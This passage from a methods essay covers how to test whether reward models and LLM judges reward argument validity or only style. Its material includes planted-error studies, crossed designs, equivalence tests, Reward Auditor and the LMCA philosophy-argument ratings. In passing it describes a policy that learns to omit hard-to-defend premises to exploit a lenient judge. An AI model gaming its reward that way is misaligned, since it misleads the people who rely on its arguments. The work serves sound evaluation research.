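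The effect of instructions varied greatly between models on the astrophysics papers:

| Model | Errors caught with a one-sentence request (%) | Errors caught with detailed instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 |

Gemini seemed almost unable to find errors when given a short prompt, but much of that was due to the prompt. Anyone using an LLM judge should therefore run the logic test with more than one prompt before concluding that the judge can't follow an argument. Zubeldia and colleagues also gave the reviewers clean copies, and most reviewers had false-positive rates below 10 percent, so the better ones weren't succeeding just by objecting to everything.

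Deleted material seems especially hard to notice. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested systems on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions, such as a missing statement that the authors had reported every measure. The systems that caught more errors also tended to make more comments, and Litvak didn't measure false alarms. For philosophy, the result suggests testing deleted premises separately from reversed ones, since a reader can see a reversed premise on the page but has to work out that a deleted one is missing.

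*Beyond Imitation* (2026), which also plants contradictions in papers automatically, points out that a system can't find an artificial error by searching online. But when the argument is a famous philosophical one, a model that knows the original could notice that P2′ is unusual without working out whether K follows.

### Do judges lower the score?

A reward model that finds a fallacy must also lower the argument's score, because only the score affects training. One of the bias tests that Ye and colleagues ran in 2024 was for "fallacy oversight", the tendency to ignore bad reasoning and look only at the final answer. Six LLM judges compared answers to 500 mathematics and science questions, and they kept between 91.7 and 98.5 percent of their verdicts when the reasoning became fallacious. A judge that read only the final answers would also have kept its verdicts, so the high rates don't show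 that the judges noticed the bad reasoning. A logic test needs to measure whether the score of the damaged answer went down.

*C2-Faith* (2026) measures detection more directly. It has a language model rewrite one step near the middle of a correct chain of reasoning so that the step is still plausible but doesn't follow from the one before. All three LLM judges caught 79.8 percent of these breaks. But a chain of reasoning lays out each step separately, while an essay may spread one inference over several paragraphs.

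*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026), which covers long research reports, is the closest published counterpart to running both tests on one judge. In 300 cases, it either planted a specific logical defect in a report or changed surface features such as length and formatting while keeping the logic, then counted how often each judge preferred the altered report. DeepSeek-V3 often preferred defective reports, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so much less often. Of the surface changes, padding most consistently led judges to prefer the altered report.

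Unexpectedly, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, was unusually likely to prefer reports with missing links between evidence and conclusion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such models fill in the missing links themselves and so overlook the defect, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

### When a charitable reader repairs the argument

An argument with an unstated premise is called an enthymeme. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) gives the example of someone who argues that you should take an umbrella because the forecast predicts rain. The argument is invalid as stated, but any reader can supply the missing premise that you should take an umbrella if the forecast predicts rain. A reward model that penalised every enthymeme would penalise most good writing.

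A reward model with low validity sensitivity could be defended as a charitable reader. Given P1, P2′ and K, it treats P2′ as P2, the premise familiar from the debate, and scores the corrected argument. But as Ryu and colleagues explain, adding the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true" makes any argument valid, so some repair is always available. Charity is reasonable when the missing premise is obvious, but much less so when it is P2, the most disputed claim in the argument. A policy trained on such scores could learn to leave out the premises that are hardest to defend.

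A tester could check whether charity is the real explanation by making the repair impossible. The proposed test adds a disclaimer to the invalid essay: "Nothing here assumes that responsibility requires the ability to act otherwise." The author now explicitly declines to assume P2, and no other premise can repair the argument. Given P1, K is true only if P2 is, so any premise that made K follow would also commit the author to P2.

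The disclaimer might lower the score just because it is an extra sentence. The tester should therefore add it to the valid essay with P2′ and K′ as well, where it is harmless because that argument doesn't need P2. The quantity to compute is how much more the disclaimer costs the invalid essay:

C = [r(P2′, K) − r(P2′, K, disclaimer)] − [r(P2′, K′) − r(P2′, K′, disclaimer)]

If the disclaimer lowers the invalid essay's score from 2.8 to 2.2 and the valid essay's from 2.8 to 2.7, then C = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Together with V from the balanced design, C distinguishes three kinds of judge:

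| How the judge treats the gap | V | C |
|---|---|---|
| Notices it and lowers the score | Positive | About 0 |
| Repairs it | About 0 | Positive |
| Doesn't notice it | About 0 | About 0 |

C may also be positive because the judge missed the gap until the disclaimer drew attention to it. One way to test this is to replace the disclaimer with a neutral sentence on the same subject, such as "Much depends on how responsibility is related to the ability to act otherwise". If the neutral sentence lowers the invalid essay's score as much as the disclaimer does, attention is the better explanation.

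This test needs only scores, so it works on reward models that don't produce explanations. The tester can also ask an LLM judge which premises it supplied, but the answer may be a rationalisation. *Faithful or Fabricated?* found that judges' explanations shifted with irrelevant labels when the texts were unchanged. Judgements were less sensitive to these labels when the judge had to write notes with quotations from the text, lock them, and then score from the notes alone. For an essay, the notes could list every premise the argument needs and quote the sentence that states it, so a judge that had been supplying P2 would have no sentence to quote for it.

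## Comparing the effect of style with the effect of validity

Suppose that polishing an essay's style raises its score by 1.2 points, and breaking its argument lowers it by 0.2. Neither number means much alone, because reward models don't share a common scale. The ratio is more useful because it shows that polish affects the score six times as much as validity does.

The unit is arbitrary because doubling both the scores and the penalty for drifting from the starting point would not change the policy that training produces. The effects would become 2.4 and 0.4, but their ratio would still be six. LLM judges have a similar problem. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that changing only the rating scale could shift a judge's measured bias by up to 0.93 points.

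One solution is to divide each effect by the standard deviation of the reward model's scores. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in AI-written Mandarin, did this with five reward models. But the standard deviation depends on the sample, so the same effect looks smaller in a mixed batch of essays than in a uniform one. Comparing style with validity in the same essays avoids this problem.

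### Four versions of one essay

The proposed design crosses style with validity, which gives four versions of each essay. The scores here are invented:

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Broken | 4.8 | 6.0 |

The style effect is the average gain from polish, and the validity effect is the average loss from breaking the argument:

S = ½[(6.2 − 5.0) + (6.0 − 4.8)] = 1.2

V = ½[(5.0 − 4.8) + (6.2 − 6.0)] = 0.2

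The interaction is the validity effect in polished essays minus the validity effect in plain ones:

I = (6.2 − 6.0) − (5.0 − 4.8) = 0

An interaction of zero means that polishing the prose doesn't change how much the reward model penalises the flaw. If the plain broken essay scored 4.6 and the polished broken one 6.2, V would still be 0.2, but the interaction would be −0.4. The reward model would penalise the flaw in plain prose but not in polished prose.

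If the reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gaps also predict how often one version would beat another:

| Comparison | Score gap | First version wins |
|---|---|---|
| Valid against broken, same style | 0.2 | 55% |
| Polished against plain, same argument | 1.2 | 77% |
| Polished and broken against plain and valid | 1.0 | 73% |

The gap in the last row always equals S − V, even when style and validity interact. A tester can therefore see whether style outweighs validity by checking whether the polished broken essay scores higher than the plain valid one. This is safer than using the ratio S/V, which is unstable when V is small. If two reward models both have an S of 1.2, but one has a V of 0.05 and the other 0.01, they would behave almost identically, yet their ratios would be 24 and 120.

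The result also depends on how strong the edits are. Adding jargon, citations and numbered premises together will produce a larger style effect than adding jargon alone, and a blatant fallacy will produce a larger validity effect than a subtle one. The tester should therefore choose the edits before seeing any scores and describe them in the results.

The plain and polished versions should both be rewrites, as in RATE, so that side effects of rewriting, such as corrected typos, cancel out. Combining this with the balanced design for P2, P2′, K and K′ gives eight essays per argument, and each cell of the table becomes the average of two essays' scores.

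Crossing two features separates their effects only if the features vary independently. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a crossed test of how models answer moral dilemmas. The test could not separate the effect of the word "yes" from the effect of the verdict it expressed, because the two always occurred together. Similarly, if every polished essay contains more phrases like "it follows that", the test can't separate the effect of those phrases from the effect of the other polish.

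### The noise floor

Scores can change even when nothing relevant has changed. The typical size of these changes is the noise floor, and a tester can measure it in three ways:

- **Repeated runs.** Score exactly the same text several times.
- **Order swaps.** If the judge compares two texts, reverse their order.
- **Control edits.** Make a harmless edit of similar size, such as changing British spelling to American.

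Researchers at Meta measured this kind of instability in *Jagged Judges* (2026). They gave nine LLM judges 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a chatbot's answer was safe, and checked how often their verdicts changed without new information. In one condition, they added a random string of 64 characters to the instructions and told the judge to ignore it.

| Change | Most stable judge | Least stable judge |
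|---|---|---|
| None (identical repeat) | 1.1% | 11.7% |
| Random string added | 2.4% | 11.8% |
| Order of two opposing arguments swapped | 1.9% | 6.4% |

The selected cases were borderline, which probably raised these rates. On five-point scales, however, a change generally counted only if the score moved by at least two points, so the rates omit smaller shifts. The noise also depended on the task, with identical repeats changing 9.0 percent of verdicts on one safety task but only 0.1 percent on a task about hedging. A tester therefore has to measure the noise floor on philosophical essays rather than use a figure from another task.

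Random changes in score mostly cancel when averaged over many essays, but a consistent penalty for edited text does not. If harmless control edits lower the score by 0.15 on average and logic-breaking edits lower it by 0.20, the loss of validity accounts for only about 0.05 of the 0.20.

Rewriting adds noise too. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) had an LLM judge rate two answers that the same model wrote to the same prompt. The two answers differ only by chance, so even a biased judge should show an average difference of zero. Over 220 prompts, the average difference was −0.05 on a seven-point scale, but differences on individual prompts had a standard deviation of 0.94. A tester could run the same check by making two polished rewrites of each essay with the same instructions.

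Repeating one prompt shows how much the judge's output varies at random, but not how much it depends on the wording of the scoring instructions (*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, 2026). *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, in two applications, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than ones that also allowed for factors such as the choice of judge and prompt. Adding more test items doesn't remove the error from these factors. A claim about LLM judges in general therefore needs several judges and prompts, but a claim about one reward model in its usual format doesn't.

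### Why "no significant effect" doesn't show insensitivity

A result is statistically significant at the 5 percent level if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. Suppose a reward model has the effects above, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1, and the tester uses 30 essays. The style effect of 1.2 will almost always be significant, but the validity effect of 0.2 will not be significant about four times in five. The tester might then report that the model responds to style but not to validity, even though it responds to both.

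Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of pairs needed. In its simplest form it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and δ is the effect to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting to detect a real effect 80 percent of the time. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.2, n is about 196. Halving the effect to 0.1 raises n to about 785.

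Pairing each valid essay with its own broken version reduces the number of essays needed. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 across essays, and the scores of the two versions have a correlation of 0.875, the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 1. Comparing 196 valid essays with their own broken versions therefore estimates the average difference as precisely as comparing about 1,570 valid essays with 1,570 unrelated broken ones.

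Scoring each text several times also helps if the judge is noisy. Suppose half the variance of the differences comes from random scoring. Averaging five scores per text then reduces n from 196 to about 118. Even unlimited repeats could not reduce it below 98, because the other half of the variance comes from the reward model reacting more strongly to some broken arguments than to others. Miller advises against lowering the judge's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, just to reduce noise, because doing so can change the average score or turn random variation into lasting differences between items.

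### Showing that an effect is negligible

To show that a reward model is insensitive to validity, the tester needs an equivalence test. The tester decides how small an effect must be to count as negligible. Bounds of ±0.1 might be reasonable, since under Bradley–Terry a gap of 0.1 means that the valid essay wins only about 52 or 53 times in 100. If the 90 percent confidence interval for V lies within the bounds, the effect is negligible. A 90 percent interval is enough because the method tests each bound separately at the 5 percent level.

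These invented results assume a standard deviation of 1:

| Estimate of V | Pairs | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 30 | −0.16 to 0.56 | −0.10 to 0.50 | Inconclusive |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | −0.04 to 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.07 | Negligible |
| 0.06 | 2,500 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.09 | Real but negligible |
| 0.20 | 400 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.28 | Sensitive to validity |

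The results in the top two rows are both "not significant", but only the one from 1,000 pairs shows that the reward model is insensitive. Even if V is really zero, a tester needs about 860 pairs for an 80 percent chance of showing that V lies within ±0.1.

The tester should choose the bound before seeing the results, because it is easy to find a bound that fits them afterwards. Kaplan set a bound of 0.3 points before testing ways to reduce the computing resources a language model needs. Storing the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 passed the equivalence test, but storing them in 3 bits did not.

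A positive control is a change that the test should certainly detect. For example, the tester could replace the essay's conclusion with one from an unrelated essay. If the score doesn't fall, it may not depend on the argument, or the test may be faulty. For instance, a model that cuts off long inputs might never process the new conclusion. Running the test on a judge known to detect flaws, as Dycke and Gurevych did with their simulated ideal reviewer, helps distinguish these explanations.

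Even a well-supported finding of no effect applies only to the settings tested. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained copies of a small model on medical advice, some of it harmful, and then measured how often they declined resources they didn't need. When the models reasoned before answering, a copy trained on 75 percent harmful advice declined only 1.2 percentage points less often than a copy trained on good advice. The test could reliably detect a difference of about 3 points, so this looked like good evidence that the harmful advice had done little. With reasoning switched off, the difference was 30.4 points. An LLM judge's sensitivity to validity might also depend on whether it reasons before answering, so a tester should try it both ways.

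### Many pairs from one argument, and many features

A tester could reach 196 pairs by writing 14 pairs about each of 14 arguments. But if the reward model happens to handle one argument well, it will probably do so in all 14 of that argument's pairs, so they are not independent evidence. With m pairs per argument and a correlation of ρ between their results, the effective number of pairs is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

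If ρ is 0.5, the 196 pairs provide only about as much information as 26 independent pairs. In practice, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one on one reading test with many questions per passage.

The usual remedy is to treat all versions of an argument as one cluster. In the study of medical advice, Kaplan had a language model write six paraphrases of most questions, then calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions rather than single paraphrases. Dycke and Gurevych used a statistical model that accounted for several altered versions coming from the same paper. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to include more arguments than to write more versions of each. If all the pairs concern determinism, no statistical correction can show how the reward model scores arguments on other subjects.

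Testing many features of style creates the opposite risk, of finding effects that aren't there. If a reward model is indifferent to 20 features and a tester checks each one independently at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Two common corrections use stricter limits for the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the feature had no effect. Here they are with invented p-values for five features:

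| Feature | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Numbered premises | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.0125 |
| Hedges | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.0167 |
| Citations | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| Famous names | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, four features would count as significant. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. It goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit, so here it keeps jargon and numbered premises. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the features it keeps. It finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and keeps that feature and all those with smaller p-values, so it also keeps hedges. It suits a broad search for biases, while Holm's method is better when even one false alarm would be a serious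 problem. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers both methods, clustered standard errors and sample-size calculations.

### Reward Auditor

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, applied many of these methods to 26 reward models, though not to philosophy. They took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better and used the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate each model's confidence in the better answer. They then altered the texts and calculated the confidence again. Comparing the two values reveals changes that counting verdicts would miss, such as a fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.55.

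A permutation test checked whether confidence fell systematically by randomly flipping the signs of the differences between paired scores many times. If the alteration had no effect, the real average difference should look like the averages after flipping. The test doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve, and they often didn't. The effect size is the average fall in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the falls. If confidence falls by 0.05 on average with a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect size is 0.5. A reward model fails if the fall is statistically significant and its effect size exceeds a chosen margin.

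Five of the ten alterations added noise to the prompt, such as typos or a meaningless web link. The other five changed the style of the answers, for example by substituting synonyms or by lengthening or translating them. Zang and colleagues corrected for the number of tests with a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that treats the two groups differently.

On general chat questions, they report that 21 of the 26 reward models failed, and that style changes did more damage than noise in the prompt. Substituting synonyms significantly reduced the confidence of 20 models, with effect sizes up to 0.45, while adding spaces around punctuation in the prompt significantly reduced the confidence of only three. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety, which is a bad sign for philosophy.

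But some of the lost confidence may have been justified. Zang and colleagues describe their style changes as preserving meaning, yet they write that synonyms and translation "alter the semantic core" of an answer. A synonym that changes an argument could rightly change a reward model's preference.

Reward Auditor also measures something different from the style effect. Zang and colleagues define an alteration as applying to both answers in a pair, so any style bonus they share cancels out. In the invented example, confidence in the valid essay is 55 percent whether both essays are plain or both are polished. Reward Auditor would find no problem, even though polish raises an essay's score six times as much as validity does. It detects something closer to the interaction, where a change of style makes the better answer harder to recognise.

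Zang and colleagues also tested whether failing the audit mattered for training. They picked five low-risk and five high-risk reward models and trained two policies with each, one on ordinary data and one on data with similar alterations. GPT-4o then compared the two policies' answers. Policies trained on altered data tended to do worse against their counterparts when the reward model was riskier, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Picking models from the two extremes tends to strengthen a correlation, so the relationship across all 26 models is probably weaker.

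## A judge trained on experts' ratings of philosophical arguments

Reward Auditor requires pairs of answers in which the tester already knows which one is better. Philosophers can rate how good they think an argument is, though they can't produce such pairs by checking who reached the right conclusion. LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is a dataset of such ratings that Cooper and colleagues described in 2025. In August 2026, researchers used it to train a language model to rate arguments as the experts had. That model seems to be the closest published equivalent to a reward model for philosophy, but nobody has yet run the full set of style and logic tests on it.

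### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Each item in LMCA pairs a position text, which may be one line or a long essay, with a critique that tries to refute it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1. The topics include ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety.

The project depends on the premise that people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree about how good an argument is. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the objection that utilitarianism struggles with infinite amounts of utility. Utilitarians and their opponents can agree that this is a sensible objection to an unrestricted version of the theory but nearly irrelevant to an author who discusses only finite cases. Cooper and colleagues admit they can't justify the premise theoretically. Their evidence is that both sides of big philosophical debates often agree on which arguments matter,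 even though few of these debates have ever ended.

Raters score each critique on seven scales:

- **Centrality:** how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** what proportion of the critique is true.
- **Clarity:** how precisely a reader can pin down its meaning after some effort.
- **Dead weight:** how much of it contributes nothing.
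- **Single issue:** whether it sticks to one point.
- **Overall:** how good it is, all things considered.

The overall rating starts from centrality multiplied by strength, which is roughly the share of the position's credibility that the critique removes. Here are two critiques of the argument about determinism and responsibility, with invented ratings:

| Critique | Centrality | Strength | Product |
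|---|---|---|---|
| Against P2: Frankfurt's Jones seems responsible although he had no alternative | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Against P1: a random event in a distant star would make determinism false without giving anyone an extra option | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The second critique is completely right, but it refutes only the half of P1 that the proof doesn't use.

Raters then adjust the product. Insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while muddled prose might lower a perfect refutation from 1.0 to 0.5. Raters must also ignore some signals that a judge that tracks fashion might reward. Appeals to authority add no strength, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" scores zero for strength unless the critique also gives a reason. Calling a claim wrong earns the same strength score as writing that it "may not hold" if the reasons are the same. Dense writing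 can get full marks for clarity if its meaning is precise.

### How closely the raters agree

LMCA has grown, and figures from different versions are easy to mix up. The version in the 2025 paper has 951 critiques. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, an announcement from the same project, mentions more than 1,000 critiques and says the team was willing to share about 500 of them. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger version released in August 2026.

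| | 2025 paper | August 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Position texts | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |

The 2025 paper reports a detailed test of agreement on 52 critiques. Four experts rated all of them and two more rated some, without seeing one another's ratings. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. They were told to change a rating only because of the arguments, not just because others disagreed.

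Cooper and colleagues measured how far each person's ratings were from the group's final average, using a weighted mix of the scales in which the overall rating counts for half. The raters' average distances ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.169 away. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because their ratings are part of the average.

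Most large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently, and discussion usually reduced them to 0.3 or less. Raters with opposite views about whether one critique's conclusion was correct still largely agreed on how strong the critique was, as the premise predicts.

Three large disagreements remained, and one of them shows how a rater's own philosophical views can affect a rating. The position text argues that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with one whose government removes their legs at birth. It argues that if the second person is unfree to walk, the first must be too. Four raters rated this critique 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 overall. The comparison persuades only readers who share the intuition behind it, and people's intuitions about freedom tend to match their theories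 of it. Cooper and colleagues found this a much smaller problem than differences of interpretation, but they acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

### What the models' scores measure

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the current LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would score about 85.

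LMCA makes up 60 percent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Another 20 percent comes from ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are logically consistent, and 20 percent from DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on decision theory. A perfect model could score about 100 on both of those, so the ceiling for the whole index is about

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

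As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Scores had been rising roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that the best models would start to reach LMCA's ceiling about a year later.

A high correlation doesn't show what a judge is responding to. Model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, and the long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues therefore warn that a model could do well just by recognising such differences. As an invented example, suppose half the critiques come from models and average 0.15, half come from people and average 0.45, and the standard deviation of all the ratings is 0.30. A judge that only detected whether a model or a person wrote each critique, without assessing any arguments, would have a correlation of 0.15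 / 0.30 = 0.5 with the experts, for an LMCA score of 50.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position text in LMCA is an argument meant to close the gap between "is" and "ought". Many philosophers, following David Hume, hold that purely descriptive premises can't establish a moral conclusion. The text offers this as a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
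2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and according to the text, both premises are descriptive. One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. The word does appear in premise 1, but only in a report of what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks that nobody ever ought to do anything can accept that report, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God.

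Another critique starts with almost the same words but is an objection to premise 2. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, and that is a moral claim. The same experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 overall and 1.0 for correctness. It wrote that premise 1 "smuggles in normative content" and called this "a well-known fallacy". It also praised the critique for recognising the hidden "ought".

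Opus 4 seems to have recognised a familiar objection without checking whether it applied. A standard complaint about arguments of this kind is that they contain a hidden "ought", and they often do. Opus 4 correctly described premise 1 as a statement about what someone believes, but accepted the critique anyway. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without thinking very much. They found that putting example ratings in the prompt could make models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

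But this is a single response, and one of the model's largest errors on the dataset. A judge's explanation also may not describe what produced its rating. Perhaps Opus 4 was confused about reports of beliefs and would have made the same mistake on any subject.

A tester could separate these explanations with a version of the argument that has the same structure but no famous fallacy. The proposed version changes premise 1 to "Aunt Dahlia believes that it is raining in Paris", keeps premise 2, and concludes that it is raining in Paris. The position text includes the claim that neither premise is a weather report, and the objection in the critique is that premise 1 is already a statement that it is raining.

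| How the judge works | Rating of the "ought" critique | Rating of the rain critique |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the objection | Low | Low |
| Recognises a familiar fallacy | High | Low |
| Confuses a reported belief with a fact | High | High |

The example also suggests a very small logic test. The objections "This fails because premise 1 makes a moral claim" and "This fails because premise 2 makes a moral claim" differ by one digit, so their style is effectively identical, but only the second is good by the experts' standards. A judge that rates them similarly isn't checking which premise makes the moral claim.

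### Training a smaller model on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports the August 2026 experiment. The researchers started with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight language model, and asked it to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. Instead of taking the digit it wrote, they looked at the probability it assigned to every digit and calculated the average. A model that gives probabilities of 0.2 to 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8 has a rating of

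0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1

This always gives the same rating for the same text, whereas written reasoning varies from one attempt to the next. It also means the experts need to supply only ratings, not written reasoning for the model to copy.

The researchers trained the model to match its probabilities to a bell-shaped distribution centred on the expert's rating. If the expert's rating corresponds to 7, the model should put most weight on 7 and some on 6 and 8. Near misses are therefore penalised only slightly, which makes sense when the experts are uncertain too. Training only on the average would have allowed odd solutions, such as splitting the probability between 0 and 9 to get 4.5. The researchers adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original model's weights fixed.

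They judged the results by ranking error. For each pair of critiques of the same position, the error is zero if the model ranks them as the expert did. If the model reverses them, the error is the difference between the expert's ratings, so swapping critiques rated 0.8 and 0.3 gives an error of 0.5. If the model rates them equally, the error is half the difference. In the 2025 paper, random guessing had an average error of 0.173.

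Before training, Qwen's error was only slightly higher with the single-digit method (0.108) than when it reasoned in writing first (0.100). Claude Opus 4.8's errors were 0.065 and 0.050, respectively.

The researchers divided the data into training and test sets in five different ways, and training reduced the error on unseen critiques every time. It closed about half the gap between Qwen and Opus 4.8, and Qwen often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those models made three passes through the training data, which turned out to be too few. On one of the five splits, the researchers trained another copy for twelve passes:

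| Language of the test critiques | Before training | Three passes | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

Twelve passes roughly halved the English error, even though this copy trained on only 262 critiques instead of 343.

### Better at spotting junk

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. On one test set, the researchers looked at critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

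| Author of the junk critique | Number | Qwen's mean rating before training | Rated 0.9 or higher before training | Rated 0.9 or higher after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, Qwen rated about 17 of the 58 worthless critiques by models at 0.9 or higher, compared with about 4 of the 42 worthless critiques by people. It may have been rewarding features of model-written prose, such as fluency or confidence. If so, training may have taught it to rely on them less.

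The way the researchers built LMCA may also explain this. To find difficult cases, they had models write many critiques and kept some that their best LLM judges disagreed on and some that those judges wrongly rated highly. So the model-written junk, unlike the human-written junk, was partly selected for misleading LLM judges. The researchers consider this selection fairly weak, and nobody chose the critiques to mislead Qwen in particular.

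Training could also have replaced one bias with another. Since most model-written critiques in the dataset are weak, the judge could lower its error by marking down anything that sounds like a language model. It would then reject the weak critiques, but also underrate good ones that sound the same. The table can't rule this out because it includes only bad critiques.

A tester could check this by using RATE before and after training to estimate how much sounding like a language model changes the scores Qwen gives to critiques of all qualities. If Qwen rewarded the style before training, the effect would start out positive and move towards zero. A negative effect after training would mean that Qwen had learned to penalise the style.

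### Paraphrases and translations

The researchers ran one kind of style test, in which the models rated reworded versions and Mandarin translations of the critiques. The trained models kept their advantage over the original Qwen on the reworded critiques, which would be surprising if they had only memorised the wording of good and bad critiques. On the Mandarin translations, the trained model did worse than the original on two of the five splits. Stopping the training too early may partly explain this, since the copy trained for twelve passes did almost as well in Mandarin as in English.

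Rewording also barely changed the ratings of individual critiques. Translation changed them more, but they were generally still similar to the original ratings.

Before any training, paraphrasing barely changed Qwen's ratings, yet the model gave 29 percent of the model-written junk a rating of at least 0.9. A judge can therefore pass a paraphrase test and still be bad at telling good arguments from bad ones. The researchers caution that a model could be relying on superficial cues that survive paraphrasing.

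Prestige signals are cues of that kind. Suppose a judge's rating is m + 0.3j, where m is the critique's merit and j is 1 if the critique contains professional jargon and 0 otherwise. Replacing a critique's jargon with different jargon leaves j at 1, so the rating doesn't change. The judge looks unbiased, even though adding jargon to a plain critique would raise its rating by 0.3. A paraphrase test can find a bias only if the paraphrases systematically change the feature that causes it.

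Translation has the same limitation, even if the result looks very different. A Mandarin translation still includes any reference to Widerker, still presents a Kantian critique as Kantian, and can preserve a confident tone or a hedge such as "probably".

The experiment did not separately test added jargon, citations, hedges or changes of philosophical school, and it did not include fallacies inserted into good critiques. LMCA's scoring rules would make some of these tests easier to interpret, because they say in advance what should happen. The following predictions are a proposal based on those rules:

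| Edit to a critique | What the trained judge's overall rating should do |
|---|---|
| Add "as most philosophers accept" | Not rise |
| Change "X is wrong because" to "X may not hold because" | Change little, unless "wrong" was an overstatement |
| Polish the prose of a middling critique | Rise by no more than about 0.1 |
| Replace jargon with equally precise plain words | Change little |
| Blame a premise that isn't at fault | Fall sharply |

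The limit of 0.1 comes from the instruction that insight and good writing together might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6. This limit could serve as the bound in an equivalence test.

Switching a critique from one philosophical school to another is harder because no rule covers the change, and a critique's strength depends partly on which intuitions the reader shares. These versions would need specialists from both schools, as in the translation procedure.

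### Would the raters pass?

A judge trained on ratings will tend to copy the raters' biases, and comparing it with more ratings from the same people can't expose those biases. If the experts give an extra 0.1 to critiques in a style they like, a judge that also adds 0.1 will have a lower error than one that doesn't.

LMCA depends heavily on one rater, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the August 2026 release. The release has only 679 more ratings than critiques, so at least 782 critiques have just one rater, nearly always Cooper. Any taste peculiar to her could therefore affect most of the dataset.

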